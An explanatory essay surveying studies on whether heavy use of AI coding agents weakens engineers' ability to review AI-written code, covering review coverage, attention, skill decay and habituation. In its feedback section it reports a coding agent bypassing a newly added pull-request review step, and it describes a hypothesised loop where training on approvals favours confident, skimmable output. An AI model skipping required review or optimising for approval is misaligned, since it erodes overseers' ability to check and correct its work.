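# Does reliance on AI erode senior engineers' ability to review AI-written software?

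## What do experienced engineers check, and how has AI changed their work?

In code review, someone other than the author reads and approves a proposed software change before the team adopts it. Nearly every organisation that writes software professionally does some form of review, and relies most on the engineers who have known the system longest. Since 2025, AI systems have come to write a large part of the code those engineers read. An engineer who kept a feel for software by writing it all day may now spend much of the day judging code that AI wrote. Whether engineers in that position continue to judge code well is disputed. This matters because in many teams, review is the last time a person looks at the code before customers depend on it.

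### From proposal to release

In an invented but ordinary case, support staff at an online shop want to look up orders by telephone number. An engineer, the author of the change, adds a search page and an instruction telling the database to build an index on the telephone column. An index is a sorted list that the database keeps beside a table so that it need not read every row. The author might write all this with a *coding assistant*, which only suggests code as a person works, or hand the whole job to a *coding agent*, which needs little step-by-step direction. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) describes an agent as a language model running in a loop, which reads and edits files, runs commands and tests, and tries again until it reaches the goal or a stopping point.

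The author then opens a *pull request*, a proposed code change that colleagues review and then merge or reject. This immediately starts automated tests, small programs that run the new code and compare its result with the expected one. Here, the tests use a practice database of a few hundred made-up orders. The index builds in milliseconds, the search finds the right orders, and every test passes.

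Next a person reads the change. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. The author or a software tool picks the reviewers, the reviewers comment on particular lines, and the author answers and revises until the reviewers accept or reject the change. The reviewer at the shop is a senior engineer who remembers that the real orders table holds several hundred million rows. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, an ordinary index build blocks every write to the table until it finishes. On a table that size, this could take many minutes, and no customer could place an order in the meantime. She asks the author to add one word to the command so that the index builds more slowly but writes can continue.

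Once she approves the change, its author merges it into the shared code. The team then releases it in stages, first to a small share of servers or customers, then to more if error rates stay normal. Staged release can expose faults that reviewers miss, but it would have done little for this shop because all the servers share one database and the index build runs once for everyone. A fault that passes review and reaches the released software is an *escaped defect*.

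The tests were competently written, but a test checks only a result that somebody thought to specify, under conditions that somebody thought to set up, and nobody had thought about the size of the table. The changed lines don't show how many orders the shop has either. The reviewer supplied *review judgment*, the ability to see whether a change is correct, fits the design and solves the right problem, including its effects outside the changed lines.

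In practice, reviewers do not always catch AI-written changes that fix one problem but cause another. An engineer at a large software company told Newman and colleagues about an AI-written fix to a mail product that solved the reported problem but would have broken the way people view mail about 99% of the time. The team noticed only after the change had merged.

### What reviewers caught before AI

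Systematic evidence on reading code begins at IBM. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) described a procedure far more elaborate than the one at the shop. It involved about four people, including a trained moderator, preferably from an unrelated project. Each studied the material alone before the group met. One of them then explained the logic branch by branch while the rest listened for errors, without stopping to design solutions. For systems software, Fagan planned on 150 lines of code an hour and limited sessions to two hours because people detected fewer errors after that.

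In a 4,439-line business program at the insurer Aetna, inspections found 82% of the errors that were ever found. The programmers' own tests found the rest, and six months of use revealed no more. In one systems project, the share was about two thirds. Both figures combine an inspection of the design with a later inspection of the code, so inspecting the code alone caught less. They also exclude any errors that nobody found. Most of the logic errors at Aetna were things the program should have handled but did not. Fagan thought people had to be taught to find errors, not just told to, with checklists of clues and rankings of recent error types.

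Few teams still inspect code this way. Instead, one or two colleagues read the changed lines at their own desks when they have time. Bacchelli and Bird examined this lighter practice at Microsoft in 2013 in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*. They watched engineers review, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. Finding defects was the most common reason people gave for reviewing, but only 78 of the comments (14%) were about defects, about half as many as were about readability, unused code and similar issues. Of those 78, 65 were about logic errors, mostly simple ones such as a missed corner case, and six were about high-level problems.

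Reviewers told Bacchelli and Bird that the hardest part of the job was understanding the change, especially the reason for it. Those who did not know the files resorted to commenting on formatting and obvious bugs. Most of the programmers surveyed (82%) said that reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback. Respondents described this feedback as deeper and more likely to expose subtle faults.

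Two years later, also at Microsoft, Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford (2015) reported much the same proportions in *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*. About 15% of comments pointed to a possible defect, and at least half concerned how easy the code would be to maintain. They concluded that reviews often fail to find the functional faults that ought to block a change. Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* fairly objects that a share of comments is not a share of defects. If 15 of 100 comments identify real faults, reviewers caught three quarters of the faults in code that held 20, but only a tenth in code that held 150. Neither Microsoft team counted what reviewers missed, so the data don't establish the title's claim. The comments do show that reviewers seldom raised deep problems, and reviewers themselves said they often understood too little of the change to do so. Ordinary review was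 therefore a doubtful safeguard against deep faults well before AI, and any claim that AI has weakened it has to be measured against that baseline.

Czerwonka and colleagues also found that when people reviewed a part of the code that was new to them, the developers whose code was under review judged only 33% of their comments useful. By the third review of the same part, the figure was about 67%, and by the fourth it matched the project's long-run average. Reviewing well seems to depend in good part on recent experience with the particular code.

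### From writing code to checking it

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, says in its prospectus for a stock-market listing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, and that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024 (reported in Montoro, 2026, *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*). The company does not define a contribution. *Anthropic admite* (iMasters, 2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into production at Anthropic in May 2026, up from a single-digit percentage when the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The two percentages may not measure the same thing, but it is hard to doubt that Claude's share has risen. Because Anthropic builds and sells the tool, its share is probably among the highest of any company and not typical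 of a bank or a hospital supplier.

Reviewers also have to deal with more code, even when the extra code adds little useful software. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) cites figures from the analytics firm GitClear showing that daily AI users produce about four times as much code as non-users but are only about 12% more productive than they were a year earlier.

Osmani, a software engineer who maintains open-source projects, thinks review used to keep pace because senior engineers happened to read code faster than juniors could write it. A coding agent now writes a thousand lines in less time than a person needs to read a paragraph, and reading speed has not changed. Newman and colleagues note that when engineers at one mid-sized company were told to double their output with AI, the review load rose to match. Monperrus concludes from the same imbalance that most changes should no longer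 wait for a human reviewer.

Changes in how engineers spend their days are harder to measure. The best attempt to follow the same people over time is Vella and Blincoe's *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026). They asked professional engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025 whether they spent more or less time on six tasks when using an AI assistant. In the second round, 82% reported spending less time writing code and 2% reported spending more. Reviewing was the only task whose average response was above "about the same", and only slightly.

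Vella and Blincoe averaged three creation tasks (designing, writing and restructuring code) and three verification tasks (reviewing, testing and debugging) on a five-point scale where 3 means no change, then subtracted the creation average from the verification average. Among the 88 engineers they could compare across both rounds, the gap widened from 0.26 to 0.53 points. That shift was statistically significant, although no single task changed significantly. The verification average was still slightly below 3 in April 2025, at 2.92, so on the whole these engineers reported writing much less and checking about as much as before. Part of the freed time may have gone into what Vella and Blincoe call *supervisory engineering work*, the effort of directing an AI system, evaluating its output and correcting it, which none of the six task labels quite covers.

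These are self-reports, and 37% of the participants were senior and 41% lived in New Zealand. The study also largely predates the rise of agents. Its second round took place only two months after Claude Code appeared, when most participants were using assistants such as GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT.

In July and August 2026, Newman and colleagues asked developers at one large multinational how their reviewing had changed. Of the 322 who answered, 71% agreed that it had moved toward higher-level concerns such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. 56% said they now put more effort into verifying that a change addresses the right problem. These answers appear to show a shift toward the work where experience matters most.

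This is also the work that reviewers at Microsoft found hardest in 2013. Osmani points out that a reviewer can ask a person why they wrote code a certain way, but an agent's reasoning usually disappears once the change exists, so the reviewer has to reconstruct the intent. The survey answers only partly support this. 49% of developers said that authors who cannot explain their own changes had become more common, while 26% said less common. But 47% said that pull requests whose descriptions lack the needed context had become less common, while 20% said more common. One plausible reading is that AI tools write fuller descriptions of changes that the nominal authors understand less well.

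### Coverage, attention and skill

Suppose the shop's index build had gone through and blocked orders for half an hour. Review could have failed in three ways. Perhaps nobody looked at the pull request before it merged, which would be a failure of *coverage*, the share of changes that any human reviews. The senior engineer may instead have approved it between meetings after reading the search page and skipping the database instruction. That would be a failure of *attention*, meaning how closely a reviewer examines a change that reaches them. Or she may have read the instruction carefully and not realised it was dangerous. That would be a failure of *skill*, meaning how likely a reviewer who reads closely is to recognise a fault that is there.

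It is useful to measure separately how many changes people review, how many of those they read closely, and how well they recognise faults, because different problems can lower the number of faults caught by the same amount. Suppose people review 90% of changes, read 60% of those closely, and recognise half the faults in what they read closely. Review then catches 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 27%, of all faults. (This assumes that faults are spread evenly across changes and that skimming catches none, neither of which is quite true.) The share caught falls to 13.5% if reviewers recognise only 25% of the faults in what they read closely, or if they still recognise half but closely read only 30% of the changes they review. A manager who counts only escaped defects cannot tell which has happened, and the remedies differ. A shorter queue might restore close reading, but it would not help a reviewer who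 no longer knows what to look for.

Coverage, attention and skill also require different evidence. Researchers can count coverage fairly easily from merge records. They have to infer attention from weaker evidence, such as the minutes between opening a change and approving it, or the number of *silent approvals*, which have no written comment from the human reviewer. A silent approval is ambiguous, since a careful reader who finds nothing wrong may also write nothing. To measure skill, researchers have to give engineers code with known faults and enough time to read it.

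A low score on such a test could have causes other than *skill decay*, the loss of an ability through lack of practice. The engineer may never have learned how index builds behave, or may be an expert reviewing unfamiliar code. AI may cause this last situation more than any other. If agents rewrite a component faster than its reviewers can follow, the share of those reviewers' comments that are useful could fall back toward the 33% that newcomers managed at Microsoft, even with their general ability intact.

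Skill decay is easiest to confuse with *automation complacency*, which is checking an automated system less because it usually works. A complacent reviewer skims the agent's database instruction because the last fifty were fine. Two related habits look similar from outside. *Automation bias* is following an automated system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself, as when a reviewer accepts an AI summary's claim that a change is safe without opening the file. *Habituation* is a weakening response to a repeated event, so the fortieth approval of the day gets less inspection than the first. All three reduce attention, and an expert can fall into any of them while her skill is intact. If a complacent expert is told that a particular change contains a serious fault, she will probably go back and find it, but the same warning is much less useful to someone whose skill has decayed.

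## Why might relying on AI weaken the judgment needed to check it?

The worry predates AI that writes code. By the early 1980s, automatic controllers ran much of the routine work in power stations and chemical plants, and people who had once run the process by hand now mostly watched it. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers automate the tasks they can and leave operators the rest, chiefly checking that the controller works and taking over when it doesn't. Both jobs need skill, and operators get little chance to practise it while watching.

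Physical skills such as timing fade without use, so a once-experienced operator who takes over may send the process swinging back and forth, as a novice would. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, because people recall best what they use often, and they develop this knowledge only by using it and finding out whether it worked. An operator in control also has a mental picture of the plant's current state, built from earlier predictions and decisions. Manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to form that picture, but someone who takes over in a hurry has to act without it.

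These losses matter most when the process is behaving strangely, because the operator then has to step in and needs more skill than usual. Checking the controller is also hard because a company installs it to make better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether those decisions are right. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. She also reported a concern that the plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of monitors who had once been manual operators, and that later generations would not have those skills.

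Bainbridge based her argument on other people's studies of plant operators and pilots, and did not run an experiment herself. She also thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they were not short of time. This favours code reviewers, who can leave a pull request open overnight, whereas an operator with a failing reactor can't wait.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies the argument to AI agents, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can study them, so people take shortcuts, such as relying on the agent's plan to predict what it will do or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who have fewer occasions to look for evidence and to doubt what they see become worse at both over time. There is less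 evidence for this loss of skill than for the shortcuts, which are lapses of attention. The work is a position paper that draws on research from several fields, including brain recordings of people writing essays with a chatbot, but it includes no measurements of reviewers.

They anticipate the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions and asks a person to authorise them. They also argue that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. These are reasons why adapting may be harder, but they don't show that people fail to adapt.

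*How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a "paradox of supervision", in which using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it takes the same coding skills that heavy use may wear away. In August 2025 the company surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed the first 53 who responded. About half of those surveyed had answered a post in the company's chat channels, and the rest had replied to direct messages. Nobody was anonymous. The study did not test anyone's skill, so it shows that some engineers with early access to these tools worry about their ability to supervise them, but not that the ability has declined.

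The interviewees disagreed about how much losing skills matters. One was sure of getting worse at software engineering but thought the skills would come back if needed. That is more reassuring about an engineer's own career than about their ability to review AI-written code, because a reviewer who no longer recognises a fault gets no signal that it is time to relearn. Another engineer rejected the idea of "getting rusty" because it assumes that coding will someday go back to the way it was.

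### The argument in four steps

Applied to code review, the argument runs as follows:

1. Checking AI-written code takes human judgment, because automated tests miss some serious faults.
2. Engineers keep that judgment by writing, debugging and designing software.
3. AI is taking over much of that work.
4. So engineers become worse at checking code while more code comes to depend on their checks.

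The first premise has good support, at least for now. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (Weber, Zimmermann and Franceschetti, 2026) describes an exam-grading system that one developer built with AI, writing no code by hand. In its worst fault, edits to one exam appeared in another. Several hundred tests and an automated check of the interface missed the fault, and the developer found it by using the system. This is only one project, but the cause was an assumption that nobody had thought to test, much like the size of the shop's orders table. The premise will no longer hold if AI reviewers learn to catch such faults reliably.

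The third premise is well supported for writing code but less so for other work. Engineers in Vella and Blincoe's matched group rated the change in their debugging time at 2.84 in both rounds, on a five-point scale where 3 means no change. Their rating for design time went from 2.94 to 2.89. Those answers mostly predate coding agents. By August 2025, 55% of the staff Anthropic surveyed used Claude for debugging every day, and the share of Claude Code sessions that involved design or planning had risen from 1% to 10% in six months.

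People mostly assume the second premise is true. It would be wrong if reviewing alone kept judgment sharp, or if experienced engineers kept their judgment for years without practice. Having good reasons to expect a decline in experienced people is different from having found one in tests.

### Practice in writing and debugging

Engineers learn a lot by accident. An interviewee at Anthropic pointed out that a person debugging a hard problem reads documentation and code that turn out to be irrelevant, but builds a model of how the system works along the way. Claude goes straight to the problem, so less of this learning happens. *Agents That Teach* (2026) similarly describes how developers used to search for answers, read explanations, compare possible fixes and write one they could justify.

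Relying on AI may harm senior engineers' judgment more by letting their knowledge go out of date than by making them forget what they know. The reviewer at the shop knows how index builds behave, perhaps because she saw one go wrong years ago. But databases change, and if an agent diagnoses the next unfamiliar failure, she may never learn what caused it.

The best reply is that reviewing is itself practice, on more changes and a wider range of mistakes than a reviewer would meet in her own code. Unlike Bainbridge's operator, who might watch steady dials for hours, a reviewer has to reach a verdict on every pull request. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) quotes a practitioner who thinks that reviewing AI-written changes "develops a critical eye for subtle bugs". The older Microsoft data fit this, since the share of reviewers' comments that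 authors found useful doubled between the first and third review of the same code.

This seems right, but only if the reviewer reads closely and later learns which of her verdicts were wrong. Even then, reviewing may exercise only part of the skill. Most of the logic errors in Fagan's inspections at Aetna were omissions. To notice an omission, a reviewer has to imagine what ought to be there. An author has to do that all the time, but a reviewer can more easily skip it when she has a finished, plausible solution in front of her.

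### Knowledge of the particular codebase

General skill is of limited use to a reviewer who doesn't know the system. For *Do You Remember This Source Code?*, published in 2018, well before coding agents, Krüger, Wiemann and colleagues asked 60 open-source developers how well they knew a file they had worked on, and compared the answers with the project's records. Developers' familiarity with a file had a moderate to strong correlation with the number of separate days they had edited it, and with how much of its current code was their own. How carefully they said they followed other people's changes to their files made no difference.

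That counts against the claim that reading changes is as good as making them, although following changes is looser than formally reviewing them and the developers rated their own knowledge. Krüger and colleagues also tested a classic forgetting curve, R = e^(−t/s), where R is the share of knowledge a person retains, t is the number of days since they studied the material and s is the strength of the memory. After s days, about 37% remains. The curve fitted the developers' answers well only when other influences, such as repeated edits, were absent. Krüger and colleagues expected repeated work on a file to refresh the memory. If agents make the edits instead, the engineer has fewer chances to refresh that memory, and the file changes in the meantime.

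Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested the advantage of authorship more directly in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*. They gave 35 students, academics and developers three short Java tasks. Each person solved one alone, solved another with a chat model and only read the description of the third. The experimenter then planted faults in all three programs, such as a number off by one or a reversed condition, and asked participants to find them. On average, they found 11% more faults in code they had written themselves than in code they had generated, and finished 20% faster. People who relied heavily on the model and engaged little with the task understood significantly less.

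The programs were tiny, and participants searched for the faults in the same session. Reviewers also don't write the changes they review, with or without AI. The result applies to review indirectly, in two ways. A senior engineer who writes less code has written less of the code around each change. The engineer who submits the change may also understand it less well, and so leave the reviewer faults they would once have caught themselves.

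*Comprehension Debt* (Osmani, 2026) defines its title term as the growing gap between the code a system contains and the code that anyone understands. Osmani retells software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey's account of a student team that found in its seventh week that simple changes kept breaking unexpected things. The code was untidy, but the main problem was that nobody could explain why the team had designed it that way. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) treats this problem as a property of the whole team, whose shared understanding wears away even if each member understands part of the system.

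*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), a review of 76 blog posts and other practitioner sources, found that gaps in understanding can build up unnoticed while the code works and passes its tests. Some teams accept these gaps knowingly. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), an engineer explained that when people could not understand code with a bug in it, the team had an AI fix the bug and then reran the tests.

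AI can also help people understand code, which is probably the strongest objection to this part of the argument. In Anthropic's survey, 42% of respondents used Claude every day to explain existing code, and some said they could now work in areas they would once have been scared to touch. An engineer reviewing an unfamiliar component at the shop could ask AI what else reads the orders table and get an answer in seconds, where she might once have waited a day for a colleague or not asked at all. This could be a real improvement for a large system that no one person ever understood.

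It is less certain that the understanding lasts. Bainbridge raised a similar doubt about well-designed control-room displays. People remember information better when they have to work out its meaning, so an operator may learn little from a display that makes everything obvious. Likewise, an explanation could be good enough for one review but teach the reviewer too little to do a later one without another explanation.

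### Feedback, and work that arrives finished

An engineer who once blocked a live database by building an index probably remembers the mistake. But if an agent writes the command, she approves it, and another agent diagnoses and fixes the resulting outage, she won't learn that her judgment was wrong unless somebody tells her. She may then approve the next such command with the same confidence.

Direct evidence for this mechanism is scarce, and AI makes some feedback faster. Weber and colleagues describe a developer who could see a new version of a student report within minutes, and so discovered that a feature built exactly to its specification was not what users needed. But an engineer learns only over months or years whether a design was easy to change or failed under load. If an agent makes the changes and repairs, the person who approved the design may not learn how well it worked.

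Agents also change when a person gets involved in the work. An engineer using a coding assistant makes small decisions as the code is written, but one using an agent sees the result after the agent has made many decisions. At Anthropic, the average longest run of actions that Claude Code took without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2 between February and August 2025, while human turns per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1. As agents become more autonomous, users may move from directing the work to approving or merely observing it, according to *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026). On the fifth day of Weber and colleagues' project, the agent bypassed a newly added pull-request step. The next day, the developer blocked it from writing to the main branch.

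The reviewer then resembles an operator who takes over without having followed the process. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey of 203 developers in which 59% found understanding and reviewing code they had not written very or extremely demanding, even though 83% agreed that agents reduced their workload. This fits Bainbridge's view that taking away the easy parts of a job could make the hard parts harder. A finished solution may also influence the reviewer's judgment. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people were more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they saw it before forming their own.

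All of this can happen without a lasting loss of skill. A lasting loss would occur only if years of starting from finished solutions left engineers out of practice at devising their own.

### Does less coding leave more time for design?

Defenders of delegation can accept the points above about low-level practice but deny that they matter. Programmers once managed memory by hand and wrote instructions for particular processors. Most no longer can, yet they build far larger systems than before. On this view, AI is the next such step, and engineers will lose skills they no longer need and spend the time on architecture, what users want, and whether a change should exist, where senior judgment was always most valuable. *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) suggests that expertise may shift toward architectural reasoning and supervision.

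Research on memory gives this view some support. In *What developers (care to) recall*, Krüger and Hebig found that developers of smaller systems considered architecture and the purpose of code the most important things to remember, and recalled more accurately what they considered important. If so, developers may forget the details before they forget the knowledge that reviewers most need.

The comparison with older tools has a weakness, though. A compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, follows fixed rules, so an engineer can usually trust its output without reading it. An agent that turns an English request into code has to decide many things the request left open. Osmani notes that two engineers working from the same specification will produce systems that behave differently, and some of the differences will matter to users. The fault at the shop was one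 missing word in a database command. A reviewer thinking only about architecture would have had no reason to look for it.

AI has also been slow to free up time for design. Engineers in Vella and Blincoe's study reported spending slightly less time on design than before, although a later survey might find otherwise. Design faults can also accumulate. An engineer interviewed for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* described a project in which AI-written changes built up for months without enough people to review them. The team eventually had to discard and rebuild a substantial feature because of its architecture. The engineer did not think AI-assisted development inherently leads to this. The paper concludes that teams have to expand their checking along with their output.

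### Where future seniors come from

Even if today's senior engineers keep their judgment, somebody has to replace them. For *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, Yu and Moon (2026) interviewed six senior engineers and eight students or recent graduates in South Korea in March 2026. Most of the seniors said they now use AI for small fixes and routine coding that they would once have given to juniors. A start-up founder had dismissed many junior engineers the year before and noticed no effect on output. He also said that he could judge AI's work only because of his long experience, and that the next generation would not be in that position. Bainbridge made the same point in her remark about "riding on" old skills.

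One senior engineer said that people are called senior because they know how work should not be done, and that juniors no longer see bad examples. A student also described seeing only good solutions and never learning what bad ones look like. Practice sessions for existing seniors would not fix this problem, because it is juniors who are failing to acquire the skill.

The sample is small and came from the researchers' own contacts, and one account contradicted the others. A senior engineer at a large company said that juniors did and learned much the same things as before, with AI added. Yu and Moon tentatively suggest that formal training protects juniors there. A senior engineer at Anthropic was sad that juniors asked fewer questions, but thought they got better answers from Claude and learned faster. People who grow up with these tools may also develop expertise in ways that today's senior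 engineers cannot imagine.

Falling employment among young developers makes the supply problem look urgent, but the cause of the fall is unclear. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites payroll data from Stanford's AI Index in which employment of US software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen nearly 20% since late 2022, while employment of older developers at the same firms grew by 6–12%. Yu and Moon caution that the market for entry-level jobs exposed to AI had begun to weaken in early 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, so interest rates and a correction after the pandemic probably explain part of the fall. Any shortage would also take years to appear, because a junior who learns too little in 2025 would not normally take on senior design work until 2030 or after.

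### How shallow review could feed on itself

Agarwal and colleagues tried to connect many of these worries in a single causal theory. They collected 38,709 web articles and Reddit threads, kept those that actually discussed code review, and drew a random sample of 3,100 from 2025 and 2026. They used language models to label the claims in each document, then built a causal model of 26 factors and 67 links between them, largely by hand.

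Agents produce more code, so each reviewer has more to read and examines each change less closely. But reviewers get better at spotting faults and learn the codebase by reading closely, so over time they become less skilled and less familiar with the code. They then catch fewer faults in the same time, or need longer to catch as many, while the queue keeps growing. Moving hours from coding to reviewing could add to the effect if, as many practitioners believe, people can review well only what they know how to build.

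This theory is based on what practitioners write, and the study did not measure any reviewer's skill. Some of the documents may be AI-generated, others come from companies that sell review tools, and many people can repeat a worry without having observed the problem. Agarwal and colleagues describe the theory as proposed, not validated. It also holds that close review builds skill and that AI help can make a reviewer more capable, so whether judgment declines depends largely on a team's expertise and how it organises review.

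Mitchell and colleagues describe another possible loop, in which reviewers' approvals change the AI system itself. Developers often train models on human approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training on their approvals would favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, giving the next reviewer even less reason to look hard. They infer this from how such training works and have not observed it in coding agents. Both loops depend on reviewers starting to read less closely, and researchers can look for that in review records now, without waiting years for skills to change.

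## Are reviewers examining AI-written code less closely?

By April 2026, people at a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses were reviewing a smaller share of pull requests than before, and commenting on a smaller share too. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used the company's unusually detailed records to follow 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer within a year. The company reached that target in the tenth month, when it was labelling about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

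### How many changes people review

The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The number of pull requests had tripled since early 2025, but the number of human reviewers had grown by only half, so each reviewer faced about twice as many. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61. Part of the fall in human review was deliberate, because late in the period the company began to let some changes through on AI review and automatic approval.

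The same records also provide evidence about reviewers' attention, though it is less clear. The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%, while silent approvals stayed at about half of all pull requests. So nearly all of the decline in human review coverage was in reviews with comments.

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved silently roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of time for detailed feedback and to have approved the remaining pull requests without comment, though they may have read some of those carefully. Because the total number of pull requests had tripled, reviewers as a group commented on more of them than before, even though the share that received comments had halved.

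Reviewers also don't seem to have examined AI-written code less closely than other code. He and colleagues compared changes with and without the company's AI label, by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the target was announced, labelled changes were no less likely to get a human review. They drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. A larger study by Zhong and colleagues, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

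The most likely cause of the thinner review at this company is therefore sheer volume. But the comparison can't rule out a general loss of care, because reviewers who had become less careful about everything would treat labelled and unlabelled changes alike. Also, He and colleagues don't know how the company applied the label, which may have gone to safer changes.

Pull requests that got a detailed review never fully returned to their earlier merge times. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a commented review took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Overall merge times fell, but only because more changes skipped detailed review. The share of changes that engineers later reverted (undid) stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality but not against slower damage.

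These results come from a single company that was keen on AI, put no limit on AI spending and had publicly committed to a numerical target. The study did not compare it with a similar company that had no target. An employer that did not ask its staff to double a metric might see a much smaller drop.

Open-source projects, whose code and reviews anyone can read, provide a second check on coverage. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that coding agents had submitted to popular projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Of these, 61% got no review, but many open-source projects review few pull requests of any kind. In projects where the researchers could compare the two, 29% of agents' pull requests went unreviewed, against 35% of people's.

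People took part in reviewing about 30% of all the agents' pull requests in those projects and about 31% of the human-written ones. But among pull requests that got any review, people working without AI reviewed 25% of the human-written ones and only 8% of the agents'. About a third of the comments that people left on agents' work were commands to an agent or another automated tool, such as an instruction to fix a failing test, compared with 6% on human-written work. Someone may well read a change closely before telling an agent to fix it, but many of these comments contain no human judgment, so managers can't treat every human comment as evidence of it.

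### Reviewers who approve more and comment less

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used public GitHub records from January to July 2025 to compare the earlier and later reviews of 400 people. Each had reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews. Comparing each person's reviews over time can show whether individual reviewers changed, which totals for a company or a project can't.

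Approvals rose from 30.1% of early reviews to 36.8% of late ones. Yu and colleagues also sorted the reviews into ten equal groups by how many pull requests from agents the reviewer had already seen. Approval rose from 27.9% in the group that had seen the fewest to 42.4% in the group that had seen the most, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines of code, fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

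In their later reviews, 52% of reviewers approved more, 28% approved less and 20% did not change. About half of the reviews in the most experienced group ended with a comment and no verdict, which GitHub allows, so reviewers were not simply approving whatever an agent sent them.

General leniency is unlikely to explain the rise in approvals of agents' changes, because the approval rate for people's changes fell over the same period. Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects for comparison. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' changes less often than people's, 30.7% against 37.8%. By June, the rate for people's changes had fallen to 29.1%, about ten percentage points below the rate for agents' changes.

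This comparison is weaker than the main result because it tracks two populations month by month rather than following the same individuals. Although 728 reviewers appear in both populations, only 26 had reviewed enough of agents' work for a before-and-after comparison. The records also contain only 207 reviews of human-written changes in July, so the gap at the end of the period is very uncertain.

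The fall in approval for people's changes is also odd, and Yu and colleagues don't explain it. Some contributors may have been submitting AI-written code under their own names. Duma and colleagues checked the supposedly human-written changes in the public dataset that both teams drew on, and removed 1,044 that agents had made. Yu and colleagues gathered their human-written changes separately, but could easily have included some made by agents too.

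### Habituation or justified trust?

Yu and colleagues think habituation, in which reviewers inspect changes less closely as they repeat the task, fits their results best. The main alternative explanation is justified trust. A reviewer who has learned that an agent's changes are usually sound has good reason to approve more of them, as she would a reliable colleague's.

Yu and colleagues use the comments to distinguish between these explanations. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, with a correlation of −0.56. Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers who had merely come to trust the agents would have approved more but inspected the code as closely as before.

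But the number of comments depends on how many faults the code has as well as on how closely the reviewer looks. A reviewer might read every change with equal care and comment on every fault she sees. If the agents improve and the faults she finds per hundred changes fall from 100 to 78, her comments will fall by 22% and her approvals will probably rise, even though she is reading just as carefully. The correlation would appear too, because changes with fewer faults get both fewer comments and more approvals.

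To choose between the explanations, one would have to know whether the agents' code got better, and Yu and colleagues did not measure that. They acknowledge this, and note that the main agents all received updates in 2025. They do have some indirect evidence against improvement:

- The median size of agents' pull requests did not fall, so reviewers were not approving more simply because the changes had become smaller.
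- Among people who reviewed several agents' work, approval rose by similar amounts for three of the four agents (between 8.7 and 9.8 points). That would be surprising if a single agent's improvement had caused the trend, but not if all three had improved.
- In separate models of each reviewer's decisions, the number of agents' changes that the person had already reviewed predicted approval better than the date did. If better agents were responsible, the date should have mattered more.

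The last point is the most persuasive, but it is still weak evidence. Each reviewer's experience increases over time, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the date, especially when the median reviewer contributed only 17 reviews. Experience might also improve the code itself, because the person reviewing an agent's pull request may be the one who asked for it, and people probably learn with practice which tasks to give an agent and how to describe them.

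The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which Yu and colleagues interpret as more waiting and less active reading. Waiting probably did increase. But the records contain only the times when the pull request opened and the review arrived, not how long reviewers spent reading, so this measure does not settle the question either.

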